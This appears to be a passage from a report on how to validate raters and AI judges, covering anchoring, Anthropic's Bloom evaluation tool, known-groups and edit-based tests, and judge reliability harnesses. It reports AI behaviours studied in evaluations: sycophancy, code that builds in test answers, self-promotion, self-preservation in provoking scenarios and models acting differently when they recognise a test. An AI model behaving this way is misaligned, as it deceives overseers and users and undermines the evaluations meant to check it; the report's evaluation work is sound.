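Even if every suggestion was helpful, the main problem for an evaluation is that labels chosen with GPT-4's help can't show how often GPT-4 agrees with people who work without it. Agreement between the annotators isn't meaningful either, because all five had seen the same list. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, citing this experiment, advises buyers of AI systems to ask whether the people behind a "human-reviewed" result judged the raw outputs independently.

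### What to withhold

These cases support the rule that raters should not see any score, verdict or expected result for an output until they have recorded their score. That includes the rater's own earlier scores, another rater's reasons and the result the researchers hope to find. Scored examples of *other* outputs can stay in the rubric, because they show what the points on the scale mean.

Raters can make their own judgement before they see the model's output, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt*. An evaluator can then keep the labels from both before and after, using the first set to measure agreement and the second to catch omissions. Rechecking some of the cases where the rater and model agreed, as well as those where they disagreed, would also stop the second set from drifting towards the model.

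Withholding too much information makes raters less accurate. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the source material. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that its sources did not say. A judge that saw only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When it could also see the sources, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range. On a large set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

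Extra context can make judges less accurate, even when it is correct. When judges checked news summaries for errors, more of their complaints were justified when they could see the article. Adding a good reference summary beside the article undid 82% of that gain, though the exact share is uncertain because an AI model decided which complaints were justified. An article can have many good summaries, and a judge may mistake a difference from the reference for an error. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. For open-ended work, a sample answer can influence a judge much as an earlier verdict does, so an evaluator should test whether it helps before including it.

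The strongest argument against the rule is that an earlier score can make a judge more accurate. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models rate 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with and without the rounded average of the expert reviewers' scores in the prompt. Including that score improved accuracy in all seven set-ups. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the experts on 84% of papers with the score and 64% without it.

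When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, the model's own score matched the supplied score 32% of the time. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same score would match one time in four, or 25%, so the supplied score had a real but modest effect on average.

The written reviews changed along with the scores. When the supplied score led a model to raise a rating that had been too low, its review usually also said more about the paper's strengths. A reader would find reasons that fit the score and no sign that the number had come from the prompt, so asking a judge to explain its rating is a poor way to detect anchoring.

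An evaluator who already has the experts' scores doesn't need the judge's. If the earlier scores are less trustworthy, the evaluator can leave them out of the judge's prompt and combine them with the new scores afterward. Suppose one rater gives an output a 6 and another, working alone, gives it an 8. The evaluator can report an average of 7 and a disagreement of two points. If the second rater sees the 6 first and settles on a 7, the average drops to 6.5, because the first rater's opinion now affects both scores, and the apparent disagreement shrinks to one point.

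## Tests of whether a score follows behaviour

A rater who sees no names, earlier scores or expected results can still give scores that have little to do with the behaviour being rated. A direct test is to change the behaviour and see whether the score changes too. An evaluator can do this by comparing models already known to differ or by editing individual texts.

### How Bloom produces a score

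Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher has described, such as flattery or resistance to being shut down. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe four stages, each carried out by an AI model:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what to look for.
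2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each has a setting, a simulated user and a system prompt (standing instructions) for the model under test.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

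The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher.

The judge is told which behaviour to look for. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later version of the tool, an AI model also writes the judge a rubric describing what scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10 mean for that behaviour. Researchers can add guidance. One example is to count any case in which a model prefers itself, whatever reason the model gives. A cut-off of 7 would include some transcripts from the 5–7 band, so an evaluator should check that the cut-off matches the rubric.

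### Ten models with a known quirk

A *known-groups test* checks whether a measure gives different scores to groups that are known to differ in what it measures. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, a study of Swedish hospital wards, predicted that patients on a combined medical and stroke ward would need more basic care than patients on a heart ward, and that two stroke wards with similar patients would not differ. The second prediction is useful because a measure that gave every ward a different score could pass the first.

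With AI models, researchers can create the groups themselves. Gupta and colleagues instructed ten models to show one quirk each, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, agreeing with users' mistakes or becoming steadily more peppy. They used Claude Sonnet 4, or Claude Sonnet 3.7 if Sonnet 4 was already known to have the quirk, and compared each model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom produced 50 transcripts for each version, and the researchers repeated this three times.

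They hid the instruction from the judge, which could otherwise have scored the instruction instead of the behaviour. They also hid it from the model that played the user, to keep that model from knowingly pushing one version harder than the other.

Bloom told nine of the ten pairs apart, with or without example transcripts. These approximate elicitation rates come from a chart in Anthropic's announcement:

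| Quirk | Ordinary model | Instructed model |
|---|---|---|
| Defends inanimate objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Agrees with users' mistakes | 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only appears to work, by building in the test answers | 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with example transcripts) | 65% | 57% |

Self-promotion was the exception. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so a valid score should have shown no gap. The 8-point difference in the table is compatible with this, since its margin of error is about ±11 points with 150 transcripts per version.

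This case supports the score because it resembles the prediction about the two stroke wards. If the judge had been reacting to some trace of the instruction, it would probably have given this pair different scores too. The instruction may explain why the models behaved alike. *Petri Bloom* includes a version that asks only for a "subtle bias" in borderline cases, which might add little to a model that already promotes itself freely.

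The support is limited, though, because nobody predicted this result. The researchers read the transcripts to explain a failure, and they do not report hiding which model wrote each one. A judge that mistook ordinary confidence for self-promotion would also produce two high and similar rates. A reader could rule this out by labelling a mixture of transcripts from both versions without knowing their source.

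### Limits of the known-groups test

Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each quirk to instruct the model and to tell Bloom what to measure. The test therefore shows that the judge recognises the behaviour as described. If a description of flattery left out insincere praise, the instructed model might not give any and the judge would not look for it, but the pair could still pass the test.

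The instructed models also differed greatly from the ordinary ones, by more than 40 points in the first three rows of the table. Two ordinary models may differ by much less, and the test does not show that Bloom can detect a small difference. Anthropic's published comparisons of 16 models used 300 transcripts per model and behaviour. For two models with rates near 20%, sampling error then gives a margin of about ±6 points on the difference, even with a perfect judge.

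A more demanding test uses several groups whose order is known. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a test with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each instructed to behave at a different level in supportive conversations. A score unrelated to the behaviour would put two versions in the right order half the time, but all five only once in 120 tries on average.

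A known-groups test can fail even when the judge is not at fault. Gupta and colleagues tested the quirk of increasing peppiness with four different models playing the user and the same judge throughout. Scores for the instructed and ordinary versions differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six with the other three. GPT-5 had mostly failed to bring the behaviour out, so there was little difference for the judge to score.

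### Forty transcripts scored by hand

To compare Bloom's judge with people, Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 judge models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23.

Forty transcripts leave a good deal of uncertainty. A standard way to estimate it is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

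z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a 95% margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For 0.86, z is 1.293 and the margin is 1.96 / √37, or 0.322. Converting the two ends back gives an interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. For 0.75, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.86. (The formula is designed for Pearson correlations, so the true intervals are slightly wider.)

Opus 4.1's lead over Sonnet 4.5 on this task is fairly convincing, even though their intervals overlap. Both judges scored the same transcripts, and their scores have a correlation of 0.85, so a paired test can detect a smaller difference than comparing the intervals can. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.02.

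The lead of these two over the other nine is harder to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that this probably helped both models. GPT-5 might have done better with prompts refined on its own mistakes. The 0.86 is still a fair description of Opus 4.1 with Bloom's prompts, since the researchers scored the 40 transcripts after they had finished the prompts.

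The researchers labelled the transcripts themselves and do not report a second person's scores for the same transcripts, so readers cannot tell whether 0.86 is as high as the agreement between two people or well below it. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the judge's prompts to fit their own reading of transcripts, so people who did not help build Bloom might agree with the judge less.

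The choice of transcripts probably raised the correlation. The researchers picked them from across the range of scores, and a correlation, like the ICC, is higher when the items differ more. The same judge would probably have a lower correlation on transcripts that were nearly alike.

**Pooling the behaviours** may have raised it too. In this invented example, two transcripts show each of three behaviours:

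| Behaviour | Human scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Sycophancy | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 |
| Flattery | 9 and 10 | 10 and 9 |

The judge gets the order wrong within every behaviour, yet the Spearman correlation over all six transcripts is 0.83, because the judge correctly scores the flattery transcripts as more extreme than the blackmail ones. Pooling transcripts across behaviours can raise the correlation in this way only if the behaviours differ in their average scores. Pooling can also lower the correlation, if the judge scores one behaviour more strictly than another. About three transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether pooling raised or lowered it.

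The reliability of an elicitation rate depends mostly on whether the judge and the labellers put the same transcripts at 7 or above, as with the thresholds for coding agents. Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human scores at the ends of the scale, 1–3 and 7–10. The researchers found no common cause for the few large disagreements, some of which involved very technical transcripts.

The Claude judges also had high test-retest reliability, almost never changing their scores across five readings of the same transcript. GPT-5 changed its scores more often. But when Gupta and colleagues acted out each scenario five times, some scenarios' scores varied considerably, especially those with averages near the middle of the scale. When a judge scores consistently, such variation must come mainly from differences between the conversations.

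### Edits that should change the score

Editing a single text allows a finer test than comparing whole models. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, applies this test to judges that decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. An AI model made one small edit to each sentence. Some edits broadened the claim, some made it firmer, and others changed only its form.

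The table shows how often seven judges changed their verdict. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Broader claim** | | |
| Stronger quantifier | "some patients" → "all patients" | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring subject added | "headaches" → "headaches and back pain" | 44.5% |
| One observation made general | "reduced pain" → "reduces pain" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "adults" → "people" | 29.9% |
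| **Firmer claim** | | |
| Condition removed | "when taken with food" deleted | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | "reduces" → "markedly reduces" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may reduce" → "reduces" | 21.0% |
| **Same claim** | | |
| Clauses reordered | | 8.4% |
| More formal style | | 5.3% |
| New formatting | | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it (*invariance*), but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have (*sensitivity*). Both figures are needed because a useless judge could get perfect invariance by giving every sentence the same verdict, or perfect sensitivity by changing its verdict after every edit.

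The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered and 8.3% of those that did not. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 9.3% and 2.1%. All seven detected broader claims more often than firmer ones.

Three human annotators judged which edits mattered by comparing 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. Their majority view confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to strengthen a claim. In an earlier version of the experiment, an AI model checked the edits and rejected all of a set of 12 verified edits that made claims firmer. Each response identified the change but treated it as unimportant. Using a model as the checker would have limited the test to edits that a model could already recognise as important.

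The 31.9% is not a direct measure of how often judges missed a change. Judges graded each sentence on a scale, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen to keep each judge's invariance at or above 90%. A grade could therefore move in the right direction without changing the verdict. But the paper defines sensitivity to include any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. For a numeric rating, the average signed change in score would be more informative.

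The judges were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may be more sensitive. The invariance figure may also be too high because it leaves out two kinds of edit that lengthened sentences. These were excluded because the annotators did not agree well enough on whether the edits preserved the claim.

A judge could agree with human labels fairly often while missing much of what an answer says. The paper tested programs that could use only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. These programs picked the answer that people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

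In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes. For 493 medical conversations, a model wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and one meant to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

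These figures probably overstate the judge's errors. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the answers and the reversed criteria, and the researchers report only a "qualitative check" of its work. An answer can also fail both the original and the reversed criterion, in which case the verdict should stay the same. For example, an answer that never mentions a scan fails both a criterion that requires recommending one and a criterion that requires advising against one.

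### Edits that should change nothing

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness is free software that generates both kinds of edit for any judge. It can edit a text so that the correct verdict is reversed, or change only the text's layout, wording or length. It also submits some texts twice unedited. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness*: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

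The table shows how often the four judges gave the correct score, on average. They gave yes-or-no verdicts about harmful responses in FORTRESS and HarmBench, and scored school essays from 1 to 6 in PERSUADE.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
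| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting harm judges' performance more than changes in wording. The first row makes this doubtful. On PERSUADE, the judges did slightly better on essays with a new layout than on unedited ones, so the layout can't explain the judges' low scores. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt performance far more than layout changes did, so only HarmBench fits the conclusion. Most of the tests also used only about ten texts, so a single text could change one judge's result by ten percentage points.

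The unedited texts matter because the harness compares each score with the correct one, not with the judge's own earlier score. A judge that gave every version of an essay a 4 when the correct score was 3 would be consistent but would fail every test. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests judges with reworded instructions, also stresses measuring how often a judge disagrees with itself when nothing changes. It warns against simply subtracting that rate, because a very erratic judge already agrees with itself so rarely that rewording can appear to have no effect.

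The harness can also edit whole transcripts of AI agents, which are closer to what Bloom's judge reads. Dev and colleagues used 16 transcripts altered to break a safety rubric and 16 altered to satisfy it:

| Judge | Violations caught | Acceptable transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
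| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The four judges did much better here than the seven that read single scientific sentences, perhaps because an agent's violation is easier to notice than a missing "may". The differences among the four amount to three or four transcripts. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations before using them.

### What passing both tests establishes

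Suppose a flattery score is higher for a model instructed to flatter than for the ordinary version, rises when an editor adds undeserved praise, and stays the same when only the layout or wording changes. An evaluator then has good reason to believe that, in similar transcripts, a higher score means more flattery as the rubric defines it.

The tests do not show that the rubric defines flattery well or that the judge would recognise subtler forms. A model told to flatter may do so more openly than one that learned to in training. A crossed design would still be needed to measure how far expectations affect the score.

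They also don't measure how often a model flatters people in ordinary use. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7 or higher for self-preservation in 82% of simulated situations designed to provoke that behaviour (its "elicitation rate"). The rate in real conversations could be far lower, because few of them give a model any reason to resist being shut down.

An elicitation rate also depends on Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, then changed the settings and ranked them again. They measured agreement between the rankings using *Kendall's W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overall agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the models running the evaluation reasoned. Sonnet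 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting, so that result is much more reliable than the order of the other three.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of recognising a test in Bloom's scenarios. Even a correct score for such a transcript can misrepresent the model's usual behaviour. *Petri Bloom* has the judge score every transcript for realism and for signs that the model suspected a test, so an evaluator can set the doubtful ones aside. This method cannot detect a model that suspects a test without showing it.

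To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, an evaluator would need to run the judge on a random sample of real conversations. People would also have to score some of these conversations, because the judge's error rates may change, as the freelance judge's did.
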